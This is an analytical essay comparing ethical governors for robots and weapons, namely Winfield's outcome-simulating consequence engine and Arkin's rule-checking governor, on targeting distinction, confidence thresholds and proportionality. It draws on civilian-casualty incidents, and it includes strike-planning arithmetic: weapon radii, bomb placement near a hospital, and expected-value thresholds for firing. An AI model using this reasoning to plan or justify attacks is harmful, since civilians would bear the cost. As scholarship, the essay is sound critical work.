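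An earlier draft, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), divides the layer into three working modules. The generation module lists options, the prediction module simulates them, and the evaluation module scores the results. In the published version, the controller lists the options, and the other two modules remain. The draft also proposes a module that would explain the robot's choices to people, but Vanderelst and Winfield did not build it for these experiments.

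The arena measured 3 by 2.5 m and contained two small tables, A and B. For each experiment, the researchers designated one table as dangerous. A red NAO played the human and a blue NAO had the Ethical Layer. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets.

The e-puck version evaluated every point on its grid, but Dennis and Fisher note that the NAO version sampled only five options, which were the two tables and three points along the human's expected path. The program discarded any point that the blue robot could not reach before the human. The robot had a good chance of arriving first because it could walk at 0.08 metres per second and the human at only 0.03.

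The program used a very simple model of the human. It predicted that the human would walk straight to whichever table was closest to their line of gaze. It also assumed that the human would stop within half a metre of the robot, would be less safe closer to the dangerous table, and would prefer the robot to follow orders.

After each simulation, the program converts the final distance d from the danger, in metres, into a safety score between 0 and 1:

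S(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

| Distance from danger | Safety |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.50 m | 0.92 |
| 1 m | 1.00 |

Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values give similar behaviour. The program then combines the scores into the desirability D of each option:

D = S(robot) + 0.75 × O, if S(human) is above 0.75

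D = S(human), otherwise

Here O is 1 if the option follows an order from the human, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order. The upper line, which counts the robot's own safety and its orders, applies when the human ends up safe. When the human ends up in danger, only the human's safety counts.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments to test whether the robot followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law protects humans from injury, including injury through a robot's inaction. The second requires obedience unless it conflicts with the first, and the third requires self-protection unless it conflicts with either. The scores below follow from the formulas, assuming that an agent that reaches the dangerous table is at distance 0 from it and every other agent is at least a metre away.

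| Experiment | Desirability of the main options | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot starts towards the dangerous table, and the human stands still | Continue 0.08, go to the safe table 1.00 | Went to the safe table |
| 2. The same, but the human orders the robot to the dangerous table | Obey 0.83, disobey 0.25 | Obeyed |
| 3. The human walks towards the dangerous table | Ignore 0.08, intercept up to 1.00 | Intercepted, then went on to its own goal |
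| 4. The same, but the human has ordered the robot to the other table | Obey 0.08, intercept up to 0.25 | Intercepted, then obeyed |

The weight on obedience, 0.75, has to lie between about 0.46 and 0.92. With a lower weight, the robot in experiment 2 would save itself and ignore the order, and with a higher one, the robot in experiment 4 would follow its order while the human walked into danger.

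To stop small measurement errors from sending the robot back and forth, the layer redirects it only if the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2. In experiment 4, the printed numbers put interception ahead of obedience by at most 0.17, so the robot should have kept to its order. It intercepted anyway, which suggests that the code differed in some detail from the published rule. The 2016 draft uses a different formula and requires the 0.2 gap between the best and worst options, a threshold that interception easily passes.

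These experiments show that a simulator can put three priorities in the right order in simple cases. The researchers ran about five trials of each experiment and changed little except the starting goals, the orders and which table was dangerous, which is too little testing to estimate how often the simulator would fail in more complicated cases.

The group later tested the NAO robot on the two-person dilemma. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports that the robot ran identical code and that in three of five trials it moved towards one proxy human and then switched to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". Neither form of the 0.2 margin could have prevented this switching. If the margin is between the best and worst options, the robot can still switch between two rescues that are both much better than doing nothing. A margin between the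 best and next best options would stop it from starting either rescue when the two are equally good. To prevent switching, the program would have to compare each new option with the rescue already under way.

### A simulator needs rules too

A simulator predicts outcomes, but someone must still decide whose harm matters most. In the Ethical Layer, the designers made that decision in the formula for D. The 2016 draft acknowledges that the evaluation module needs "a set of ethical rules".

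Rules in this form are easy to get wrong. Suppose nobody has given an order and the robot has two options. In the first, the human ends up 33 cm from the danger, with a safety of 0.69, and the robot stays well away. In the second, the human is completely safe but the robot ends up at the dangerous table. The published formula gives the first option 0.69 and the second 0.08, so the robot would protect itself at the human's expense. Asimov's laws require the opposite, and Vanderelst and Winfield say the formula ensures it. None of the four experiments offered such a choice, so they could not have revealed the problem. The formula in the draft adds the two safety scores when the human is safe, and it ranks the options correctly.

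Dennis and colleagues make the ranking explicit in a rebuilt consequence engine, partly so that software could verify its choices. The engine ranks humans above robots and gives each kind of outcome a severity score. For each action, it adds up the predicted severity for humans, then keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It does the same for robots among the actions that remain. The controller then picks the remaining action that takes the robot closest to its goal. In the example of the hole, the first step leaves only "ahead right", so the danger to the robot doesn't affect the choice.

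*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a later version of the governor in which Asimov's laws are explicit rules. The program treats the simulator's predictions as facts and applies the rules to them, comparing the options in pairs and marking which is preferable under the laws. This governor still chooses by predicted outcomes, but a person can read its priorities without working through a formula.

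### Is it really consequentialist?

Vanderelst and Winfield say they aim to implement consequentialist ethics in their robots, and contrast their method with governors that check logical statements. But in *Machine Ethics* (2019), Winfield, Michael and colleagues class the same robots as "constraint-based", meaning that predefined rules limit what they do, and group them with a robot mediator that has one of Arkin's governors. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) likewise describes the consequence engine as following rules very similar to Asimov's laws.

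The consequentialist label fits the rebuilt engine well, because the engine adds up harm across all humans and would harm one person to spare two others. If two people are about to fall into the hole and the robot can save them only by pushing a third person in, pushing scores 10 for harm and doing nothing scores 20, so the engine would push. A governor that only counts deaths would fire on the family's car to stop the rocket convoy for the same reason. A rule checker that prohibits pushing people into holes would block the push. Winfield, Michael and colleagues quote a German government rule for driverless cars that forbids offsetting victims against one another, which is what this engine does.

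It fits the Ethical Layer less well, because that robot gives weight to orders. The program does this by counting disobedience as a bad outcome for the human, on the assumption that humans like their orders to be followed. A designer could treat any duty this way. For example, a very large penalty for the outcome "the robot attacks a civilian" would work almost like a prohibition, although the simulator would still formally be comparing consequences.

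The label is therefore a poor guide to a governor's values. For engineers, the more useful distinction is between rules about the proposed action and rules about its predicted result. The second kind protects people only when the prediction is right.

### What would have to change for a weapon?

A weapon that used the e-puck's rule would be useless, because shooting a person endangers that person and holding fire usually doesn't. The rule would protect an enemy machine-gunner as much as it would a child. A designer would have to score harm to an enemy fighter differently from harm to a civilian, and change that score as soon as the fighter surrendered. Hitting a lawful target would also need some positive value, or the governor would have no basis for choosing to fire. A wrong label from the perception system could then reverse an outcome's score, even if the simulator had predicted that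 outcome perfectly.

The rescue robots could also recover from a bad prediction in a way that a weapon cannot. When the engine mispredicted the proxy human's path, the next cycle corrected the robot's course half a second later. The robot could act on a rough forecast because driving a few centimetres in the wrong direction did no harm. A drone can revise its plan while it follows a convoy, but once it has dropped an unguided bomb, a better forecast is no use. The prediction therefore has to be good enough before release and cover everything up to the explosion.

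Another difficulty is predicting what the opponent will do. Straight-line predictions work well when other agents ignore the robot. In one of Winfield's experiments, an e-puck with a consequence engine travelled down a corridor among five robots that moved at random. The engine made it travel slightly farther but reduced the chance of another robot coming within its safety radius to zero. Predictions were less reliable when the other robot also made them. When two robots with the same engine approached each other, they turned the same way in one of five runs because each had predicted that the other would go straight. They recovered after briefly sidestepping in the same direction, as pedestrians sometimes do.

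Neither robot was trying to mislead the other, but an enemy would have good reason to try, and the NAO's model of people would make it easy. The robot infers a person's destination from the direction of their gaze, so a fighter could look at one building and walk to another. In some experiments, the robot called out "danger!" to the proxy human, and if the proxy replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it as responsible and let the proxy continue. This is reasonable with a careless colleague, but an enemy could give the same reply and carry on with an attack. Winfield cautions that a robot that can predict its own behaviour may not be able to predict anyone else's.

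Vanderelst and Winfield think that building a good enough model of people may be the hardest part of the design. They still believe it is feasible for robots with limited jobs, such as military robots, driverless cars and personal assistants. Their evidence includes a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting them. The people in those studies had little reason to deceive the robot. A model for a weapon would need to account for several intentions that fit the camera footage, and for the possibility that someone has staged the scene.

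Sensing would have to improve as well. In the laboratory, cameras followed reflective markers on every robot, and the researchers supplied the location of the danger. In the Elektor interview *Professor Alan Winfield*, Winfield names accurate sensing as one of the hard problems still to solve and says a practical ethical robot is "still a long way ahead".

A designer would also need to limit the governor's authority. The original engine was meant only to block actions, but the Ethical Layer can replace the robot's goal with its own, as when the NAO abandons its route to save someone. On a weapon, the same power would let the governor order a shot that neither the controller nor a commander had proposed, if its simulation predicted less harm overall. Arkin's governor can only permit or suppress a proposed attack. A simulator for a weapon could have the same restriction, but it could then prevent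 harm only by holding fire or by letting the controller choose a less harmful option from its own list.

### Winfield on military robots

Winfield's papers on these robots include military robots among the possible uses of such methods, but mention them only briefly. The 2016 draft suggests that designers should be able to write ethical rules for a military robot with a limited job, because it is easier to define a good driver than a good person. The published version still mentions military robots, but in connection with models of human behaviour instead of ethical rules.

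*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) shows that changing one line of code can make a helpful robot aggressive, and concludes that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse. Vanderelst and Winfield call for regulation backed by legislation, and note that national and international law already applies to robots used as weapons. They describe robots as tools, and insist that humans must always be responsible for making them behave well. On that view, a commander could not blame the governor for an unlawful strike.

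*Machine Ethics*, by Winfield and his co-authors, adds that people should delegate moral responsibility to machines only with great care, and that it is unclear whether anyone should build machines that reason about ethics at all. In 2019, they knew of no such machine in real use, and they judged that reliably perceiving and choosing between two bad outcomes in the real world was far beyond the technology of the time. Machine perception has improved a great deal since then, which weakens the technical objection but not the one about responsibility. These remarks are not a position on whether states should ban autonomous weapons.

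## Which design is better at telling who may be attacked?

In both designs, the perception system must label a person as a fighter, a civilian or a fighter who has just surrendered before the governor can approve an attack.

In Arkin's design, the label consists of a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and the confidence in that classification. Each class has its own mission threshold. Outside intelligence can change the confidence, and if it stays too low, the robot can use tactics to increase it, presumably by moving to a better viewpoint.

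The threshold turns a probability into a true-or-false assertion, TargetDiscriminated. If the threshold is 0.95, the constraints treat a target at 0.951 the same as one at 0.999. Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate discrimination was a major assumption. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the hard judgement comes before the coded rules, because a machine must classify people case by case before it can apply them.

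Uniforms used to make it easier to tell who may be attacked. Parsa argues in *Targeting in International Law* that they sustained the legal categories of civilian and combatant by making fighters visibly different. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) observes that armed groups that are weaker in conventional warfare have learned to avoid such signs. A perception system then has to rely on what people do, which can be ambiguous, since a man digging beside a road may be planting a bomb or clearing a drain.

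### Legal status is not an effect of the attack

Suppose two men are on neighbouring roofs, one a sniper and the other fixing an aerial. A simulator can predict the missile's path, the blast and each man's chance of dying. The predictions for the two strikes may be physically identical, because fragments injure a sniper and a repairman in the same way. Only the strike on the sniper is lawful, because of a difference between the men that existed before launch. The simulator can count the sniper's death as a military gain and the repairman's as harm only if each man has already been labelled correctly.

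A consequence engine compares the consequences of the robot's own actions, which does not establish whether a person may be attacked. A defender of simulation could reply that a person's status sometimes depends on consequences: whether a civilian who loads a truck is taking a direct part in hostilities may depend on where the cargo is going. But those are consequences of the civilian's action, and none of the drone's options changes what is in the truck.

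Dennis and Fisher argue that consequence engines can predict safety outcomes, such as whether a person will come close to a hazard, but are not effective at identifying risks to someone's free will. They also doubt that simulation could identify privacy risks within small groups, such as a family and its health workers. They conclude that a machine handling several ethical features needs several ways of gathering evidence. They do not discuss combatants, but their argument applies well to legal status, since a better model of blast and movement would not show whether someone belongs to an armed group.

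### Predicting how a fighter would behave

Simulation is more useful for distinction if it models the person instead of the missile. The governor could predict what a fighter would do next and what a civilian would do next, then compare both predictions with what the sensors record. If p is the initial probability that the person is a fighter and b is the observed behaviour, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

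P(fighter | b) = p × P(b | fighter) / [p × P(b | fighter) + (1 − p) × P(b | civilian)]

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes an incident that shows how this could work. A car kept approaching a military checkpoint despite warnings, including a pen flare. The soldier on duty noticed the air was hazy and fired a second flare instead of shooting. The driver saw it and stopped.

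Suppose, for illustration, that the soldier starts with a 0.6 probability that the driver is an attacker, and that a civilian would stop for the second flare 90% of the time and an attacker 10% of the time. The probability of an attacker falls to 0.14 if the car stops and rises to 0.93 if it keeps coming, which is still below a threshold of 0.95. The flare is informative because civilians and attackers would react differently to it. An outcome-simulating governor could search for actions like this because it already predicts the response to each option, while a rule checker could use only those its programmers had listed.

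Fixed rules can also remove a useful test. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had harmed civilians. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, this increased civilian harm overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people.

The best example in favour of behaviour prediction comes from Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010. CNA (2018), a report from a US military research organisation, describes a Predator drone crew watching vehicles that they believed were about to attack American troops. Over about three and a half hours, the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were 12 km from the troops. A model of people driving to an attack would have fitted these movements worse and worse. The crew kept their original belief, and helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian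 casualties.

Prediction could also help identify surrender. Someone giving up should stay still or move slowly with their hands in view, while someone only changing position will probably run for cover. But surrender is a form of communication, and the meaning of a raised white cloth cannot be worked out by predicting where a person will walk. In either design, the perception system has to recognise the sign.

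The main weakness of this approach is that its model of civilian behaviour may be wrong. At some checkpoints, soldiers used green lasers to warn drivers to stop. Civilians took green as a signal to proceed, and soldiers fired on them when they did. A simulator built on the soldiers' assumptions would have treated each of these drivers as a probable attacker. Smaller errors can also distort the estimate. If dust means that only half of civilian drivers would stop for the second flare, the probability that a driver who keeps coming is an attacker is 0.73 instead of 0.93.

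People also interpret behaviour to fit what they already believe. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, studied US military records of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Before a 2015 strike in Mosul, analysts saw up to seven men outside a villa, some opening and closing a gate for vehicles, and took this as a sign that Islamic State controlled the building. They saw no weapons, but the military argued in its report that the group hid its weapons to avoid detection. The strike hit two family homes and killed four civilians. Explicit probabilities would at least expose the flaw in this reasoning. If fighters hide their weapons so well that they look like civilians, seeing no weapons is no reason to raise the probability that they are fighters.

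But checking a prediction against events doesn't always correct a mistake. In November 2016, a task force near Raqqa mistook white bags in a compound for ammonium nitrate and struck a truck that had left the compound. The operators thought they saw secondary explosions, which seemed to confirm that the truck was carrying explosives, and their commanders approved strikes on three buildings. Analysts later found that there had been no secondary explosions, only a blast reflected by a nearby building, and that the compound was more likely a cotton gin. A real secondary explosion would have revealed what the target was, but only after the first strike.

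### Confidence thresholds and expected value

Even with the same probability, the two designs can reach different decisions. As an illustration, suppose there is a 0.6 chance that a person is a combatant. The designer gives a correct strike a value of 10 and a wrong one a cost of 12. The expected value of firing is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = +1.2

A governor that maximises expected value approves the strike if holding fire scores zero, but a rule checker with a threshold of 0.95 blocks it. The treaty's presumption of civilian status also forbids the strike, because a 40% chance that the person is a civilian counts as doubt on any ordinary reading.

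More generally, if a correct strike has value V and a wrong one does harm C, the expected-value rule is to fire whenever the probability that the strike is correct exceeds C / (V + C). The figures below are also illustrative.

| Value of a correct strike | Cost of a wrong strike | Probability above which firing scores better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.95 |
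| 100 | 190 | 0.66 |

In the second row, the governor would approve killing someone who is 70% likely to be a civilian. A designer can reproduce the 0.95 threshold by weighting the harm of a wrong strike at 19 times the benefit of a correct one, as in the third row. But if a commander values the next target ten times as much, the required probability falls to 0.66, whereas a fixed threshold would stay at 0.95.

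This comparison is unfair to simulation in one respect, because a simulator can also evaluate waiting. If another look would settle the person's identity but the person might escape first, a 0.6 chance of a combatant worth 10 gives waiting a score of 6 multiplied by the chance that the person is still there. That is higher than the +1.2 for striking now as long as the chance of escape is below 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a similar example, in which a doctor can treat a skin complaint with a drug that will probably relieve it or with one of two others, a complete cure and a fatal drug, that the doctor cannot tell apart. The sensible choice is the first drug, even though it is certainly not the best one. A simulator that evaluates waiting would often choose to wait for the same reason, but it would still approve the 0.6 strike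 if there were no time for another look.

Thresholds also allow mistakes. If a governor approves 100 strikes at exactly 0.95 confidence, and the confidence figures are accurate, on average five will hit the wrong person. The chance that all 100 are correct is about 0.6%.

The confidence figures may also be wrong for the place where the weapon is operating. A classifier might correctly label 95% of combatants but also label 5% of civilians as combatants. Where half the people are combatants, its combatant labels are right 95% of the time. In a town where one person in 20 is a combatant, they are right only half the time. If the engineers calculated the confidence for the first setting, the governor in the town would receive a figure of 0.95 when the correct figure was 0.5. The expected-value rule would use the same wrong figure, so neither design avoids this problem.

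### Can an absolute prohibition allow any risk?

The five expected errors raise a problem for anyone who thinks that intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether the skier is setting it off on purpose.

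In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney explains why the simplest ways to apply a prohibition under uncertainty fail. If any chance of breaking the prohibition rules an act out, then almost every act is wrong, and no soldier could fire. If the prohibition applies only when an act is certain to break it, it rules out almost nothing. A threshold between the two avoids both results but looks arbitrary, because it is hard to explain why a 27% chance of doing wrong would be acceptable and a 28% chance strictly forbidden.

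A threshold can also lead to contradictory decisions. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and two men each have an independent 0.96 probability of being fighters. The governor may approve a shot at either man, but it should refuse a plan to shoot both, because the probability that both are fighters is 0.92. In Arkin's cemetery scenario, the program treated a muster of soldiers as one target. If a group has 20 members, each with an independent 0.99 probability of being a fighter, the probability that all of them are is about 0.82. A designer has to decide whether the threshold applies to each person or to the group.

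Jackson and Smith conclude that uncertainty is fatal to absolutist theories. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the rule applies to each person separately, so the chance of an error somewhere in the group does not matter morally in itself. Courts foreseeably convict some innocent people, but these convictions are not intentional violations as long as the evidence in each case meets the standard of proof. This reply is reasonable for a soldier deciding about one person but less convincing for an engineer who sets one threshold for thousands of decisions, especially since a program that mistakes one farmer's sickle for a rifle will probably make the same mistake with the next farmer's.

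*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses another way out, which is to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. Arkin's governor in effect does this when it turns a confidence of 0.96 into "discriminated". Ignoring small chances does not justify a threshold of 0.95, since somebody must still decide whether a 5% chance is small enough to ignore.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, rejects thresholds. His *In dubious battle* considers one modelled on the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt", finds the objections to it insurmountable, and proposes fitting the ethics of killing into decision theory instead. Lazar also argues that a killing is worse the more likely it was that the victim was not liable to be killed. Tarsney objects that giving moral wrongs finite values, so they can be used to calculate expected value, abandons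 most of what made the theory deontological. The fourth row of the table shows why this matters for a weapon. If the weight given to a wrongful killing is finite, however large, some target can be valuable enough to justify a strike on weaker evidence.

Tarsney defends a threshold differently, using stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney's examples concern promises, but the reasoning also applies to a drone. Firing on a civilian would have a value of minus infinity, and sparing one a value of plus infinity. If the target is a fighter, both options would have finite values, with firing worth more. Holding fire then dominates firing whenever the probability that the target is a fighter is 0.5 or less.

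This produces a threshold that is not arbitrary, but it is very low for a weapon and would not rule out the strike at 0.6. Above 0.5, neither option dominates, so the argument gives no reason to fire. However, if the designer also treats an order to attack fighters as an absolute obligation, the same reasoning would require the drone to fire at any probability above 0.5.

*Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) examines what soldiers may do when they are unsure about a target. Haque criticises the "Balancing Approach", in which the required certainty depends on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations, much as it does in the expected-value rule. In many situations, this approach would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or almost certainly, civilians. Haque instead requires soldiers to have at least a reasonable belief that a person is a combatant before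 attacking. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on the harm that errors would cause, but killing counts as worse than letting die. With rare exceptions, targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat need conclusive evidence.

Haque also requires soldiers to accept the risk needed to reach the required certainty or hold their fire. A robot could do this more easily than a soldier, since it can move closer for a better view without risking a life. Arkin's mission-specific thresholds could encode the rest of Haque's requirements, with a fixed minimum and a higher setting for targeted killings.

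*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) argues for replacing Haque's reasonable belief standard with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. An evidential standard is easier to program, but "preponderance" usually means "more likely than not", which would permit the 0.6 strike.

### How often do soldiers attack the wrong person?

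CNA found that about half of all civilian casualties from US action in Afghanistan were caused by misidentification, in which soldiers attack civilians they mistake for a military target. In Kunar province in 2011, American soldiers saw people digging and moving rocks near a position from which the soldiers had been fired on before. One seemed to have a weapon slung across the back, and none wore the headscarves that local women usually wear. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four. The girls had been cutting grass with metal sickles and using their headscarves to carry it.

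Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish two kinds of misidentification, based on about 2,000 incidents from several conflicts. In misperception, a civilian's appearance or behaviour seems threatening, as in Kunar. In misassociation, soldiers attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong person, for instance when a surveillance team starts following a civilian's car instead of the fighter's. More precise weapons don't help when the target is a civilian, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that efforts to reduce civilian harm in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2008 failed because commanders assumed that civilians were dying near valid targets.

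The figures for Iraq and Syria are lower. Hathaway and Khan cite a New York Times analysis that found misidentification in only 4% of the cases the military accepted as credible. At the sites the newspaper's reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. The Afghan and Iraqi figures are not directly comparable, because the Afghan figures include ground fire and the Iraqi figures cover air strikes. The gap between 4% and 17% suggests that militaries miss many of these errors. Investigators who relied on the same video as the people who approved a strike could easily repeat their mistake. After one strike in Ramadi, a review concluded that an "unknown heavy object" someone had dragged into a building was probably a child.

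Neither governor would necessarily have prevented the attack in Kunar. If the perception system had labelled the girls as combatants with high confidence, a rule checker would have found a positively identified target with no protected site nearby, and an outcome simulator would have predicted that a strike on the remote hillside would put no civilians at risk.

Prediction has a clearer role in detecting misassociation. If a car appears somewhere the tracked car could not have reached in time, it is probably a different car. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend software that warns operators of such swaps. A rule checker could then refuse to approve an attack if tracking had been interrupted since the target was first identified.

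The Uruzgan attack shows an advantage of strict rules. Analysts watching the video had told the drone crew that children were present, but the information never reached the troops who made the decision. A constraint that blocked an attack while any report of children was unresolved would have stopped the strike, if the governor had received the analysts' messages directly. In an expected-value calculation, a strong belief that the vehicles were hostile could have outweighed the same report.

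The rule-checking design is therefore safer for the final decision about who may be attacked, because it can refuse in cases of doubt however valuable the target is. Behaviour prediction is more useful for improving the confidence figure before the governor applies its threshold. The Afghan experience also suggests that better information can considerably reduce civilian harm without any change in the final rule. From 2009, international forces paid more attention to normal civilian life in each area and moved some decisions out of the heat of the moment. Together with new guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, these changes reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, and CNA found no apparent negative effect on the missions.

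## Which design judges proportionality better?

Once a proposal has passed the prohibitions and obligations, Arkin's rule-checking governor must still determine whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A list of protected people and places cannot settle this, so a component called the collateral damage estimator predicts what each weapon would do from each release position. It can then move the attack, change the weapon or stop the drone from firing.

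### How Arkin's estimator works

Arkin's group invented the statistics for the simulated drone's weapons. For an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles, they were:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Combatant casualty radius | Non-combatant casualty radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
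| GBU-12 (500-pound bomb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The non-combatant radius is twice the combatant radius, presumably as a safety margin, since fragments travel equally far whether or not the people nearby are combatants.

A second table, also hypothetical, sets how much collateral damage the drone may cause. Military necessity runs from 1 for the least important targets to 5 for the most important, and damage has four levels, from none to high.

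| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the drone may cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The estimator combines the two tables in a search:

```
start with the most effective weapon
repeat:
    for each release position that would neutralise the target:
        skip it if it breaks a prohibition
        estimate the carnage
        remember the position with the least carnage
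    if that carnage is acceptable for this target:
        return the weapon and the position
    otherwise:
        switch to a less effective weapon
        if no weapon is left: do not fire
```

The group uses "carnage" to mean the structural damage and casualties that an attack would cause. It calls the calculation of carnage utilitarian, so the best-known rule checker contains a small outcome simulator.

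Whatever numbers replace the placeholders, the bottom row of the second table permits any amount of damage at level 5, so the governor stops applying the proportionality rule to the most important targets. The law allows more civilian harm for a very important target than for a minor one, but not unlimited harm.

### The convoy beside the hospital

In the group's second scenario, the drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Necessity is 2, so the drone may cause no more than low collateral damage.

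The proposal passes every prohibition. The governor's rule on hospitals forbids attacking or damaging a hospital but does not cover targets nearby. Cemeteries had wider protection, and the governor had blocked the attack on the funeral because the soldiers were near one. The obligation to engage enemy convoys also applies, so the search begins with the GBU-12.

Some release positions would put the hospital inside the 500-foot structural damage circle, and the prohibition rules them out. Others would exceed the limit for this target by damaging the apartment building. The search then finds a position that damages neither building. The people in the taxi may die, but the estimator counts that as low collateral damage and the governor approves the bomb.

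The search has room to move the bomb because the combatant radius is generous. A GBU-12 that lands 1,000 feet from the convoy still counts as neutralising it, so the drone can aim well to one side. If the true radius were 100 feet, the drone would have to aim almost directly at the trucks, and the buildings would be safe only if they stood far enough away.

A bomb that spares the hospital's structure could still hurt the people inside. If it lands 600 feet away, the building is outside the structural damage circle and the prohibition is satisfied, but every patient is well inside the 2,000-foot circle for non-combatant casualties. A full hospital should push the carnage estimate far above "low", yet the taxi's occupants are the only potential deaths in the group's account. That can be right only if both buildings were more than 2,000 feet from the impact or the program treated people indoors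 as sheltered. Walls stop many fragments, but they don't protect a patient beside a window or one who depends on mains electricity.

An engineer could close this gap by testing the hospital against the casualty circle instead of the structural one. The drone would then have far fewer places to drop the bomb, and the convoy would escape more often.

### Does the search find the least harmful attack?

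The governor's search can miss the least harmful option because it finds the best position for one weapon and stops as soon as the result is acceptable. Suppose one bomb has a 90% chance of success and would kill two civilians, while another has an 88% chance and would kill none. If two deaths count as acceptable, the governor approves the first bomb and never examines the second. That choice meets the limit on excessive harm but not the separate duty to choose weapons that minimise harm.

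The taxi shows the same problem. A Hellfire would have spared its occupants unless they were within 20 feet of the impact. One missile has only a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy, but the drone carried four. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

A commander could reasonably consider a 59% chance of success too low. In that case, the drone could fire the missiles first and drop the bomb only if all four failed. This plan has a 96% chance of success and endangers the taxi in only 41% of attacks, provided the convoy does not scatter after the first explosion. Arkin's search cannot find this plan because it considers one weapon at a time. An outcome-simulating governor could find it, because it can run a sequence of shots through its internal model like any other action.

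This flaw is easy to repair. The program could test every weapon and then pick the least harmful one that is effective enough. Somebody would have to decide whether "effective enough" means 59% or 90%.

### Estimating the harm

*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (Zając, 2023) divides the judgement into three steps: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the damage is excessive. A different person can do each step, and software can do the first, which Zając considers a matter of physics, not ethics.

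Armed forces already use software for it. The US collateral damage estimation methodology began as a way of predicting damage to infrastructure and later came to include civilian deaths. One of its tools, nicknamed "Bugsplat", combines imagery with other data to estimate harm, and a reference table of population densities helps planners judge how many civilians are likely to be in the area. At its simplest, the arithmetic is

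expected deaths = area affected × people per unit of area × chance that each person dies

The probability that each person inside the radius dies matters as much as the radius itself. A circle with the 2,000-foot radius in Arkin's weapon table covers about 1.17 square kilometres. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, about 5,800 people would be inside it. The estimate is 58 deaths if each has a 1% chance of dying, and about six if the chance is 0.1%. Arkin's table does not include this probability.

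Military models often leave out secondary explosions, such as ammunition in a truck set off by a bomb, and the later effects of losing essential services. Zając imagines a strike on a bridge that also knocks out the power station beside it. Some people then die of treatable illnesses because they cannot charge their phones to call an ambulance. The proposed remedy is a database of essential sites with restrictions on attacking them, which a rule checker could enforce. This works well for a single water plant, but less well for the tenth strike on an electricity grid that has already lost nine substations. Geairon (2026) argues in *Deciding under algorithms* that the law requires attackers to anticipate such indirect, cumulative and systemic harm. Estimating it would take a simulator with a model of the grid, rather than a list of sites.

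Even a good simulator can mislead if it reduces its predictions to an average. For example, a governor that refuses any attack expected to kill more than five civilians might evaluate three hypothetical attacks.

| Attack | Average deaths | Chance of more than five deaths | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people will certainly die | 4 | 0% | Approve |
| 10% chance that 40 people die | 4 | 10% | Approve |
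| 1% chance that 600 people die | 6 | 1% | Refuse |

The second attack might be on a position beside an apartment block that its 40 residents have probably left. Checking whether they have left would be a useful precaution, but a predicted average of four deaths wouldn't trigger it. A program that kept only the most likely outcome would do even worse, because it would report no deaths. A better governor would keep the whole range of predictions and apply a second limit, such as a maximum 2% chance of more than five deaths. It would then refuse the second attack until the drone had checked the building. Engineers can't derive the 2% from physics, so a lawyer or commander would have to choose it.

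Simulation is clearly the better tool for this part of the judgement, and Arkin concedes this in his own design. However, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, reduced civilian harm. Maven mainly finds targets, though, so this is weak evidence about damage estimation.

### How much harm is too much?

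Once the governor has an estimate, it needs something to compare it with. Let H be the expected civilian harm, A the military advantage and k the exchange rate between them. The governor permits an attack only if

H ≤ k × A

Simulation helps more with H than with A, because the value of a target depends on plans that the drone may not have access to. A tank that may hardly matter in a field matters a great deal when it blocks the main road of an offensive. Zając notes that commanders can often estimate how many people an attack will kill but rarely how many it will save.

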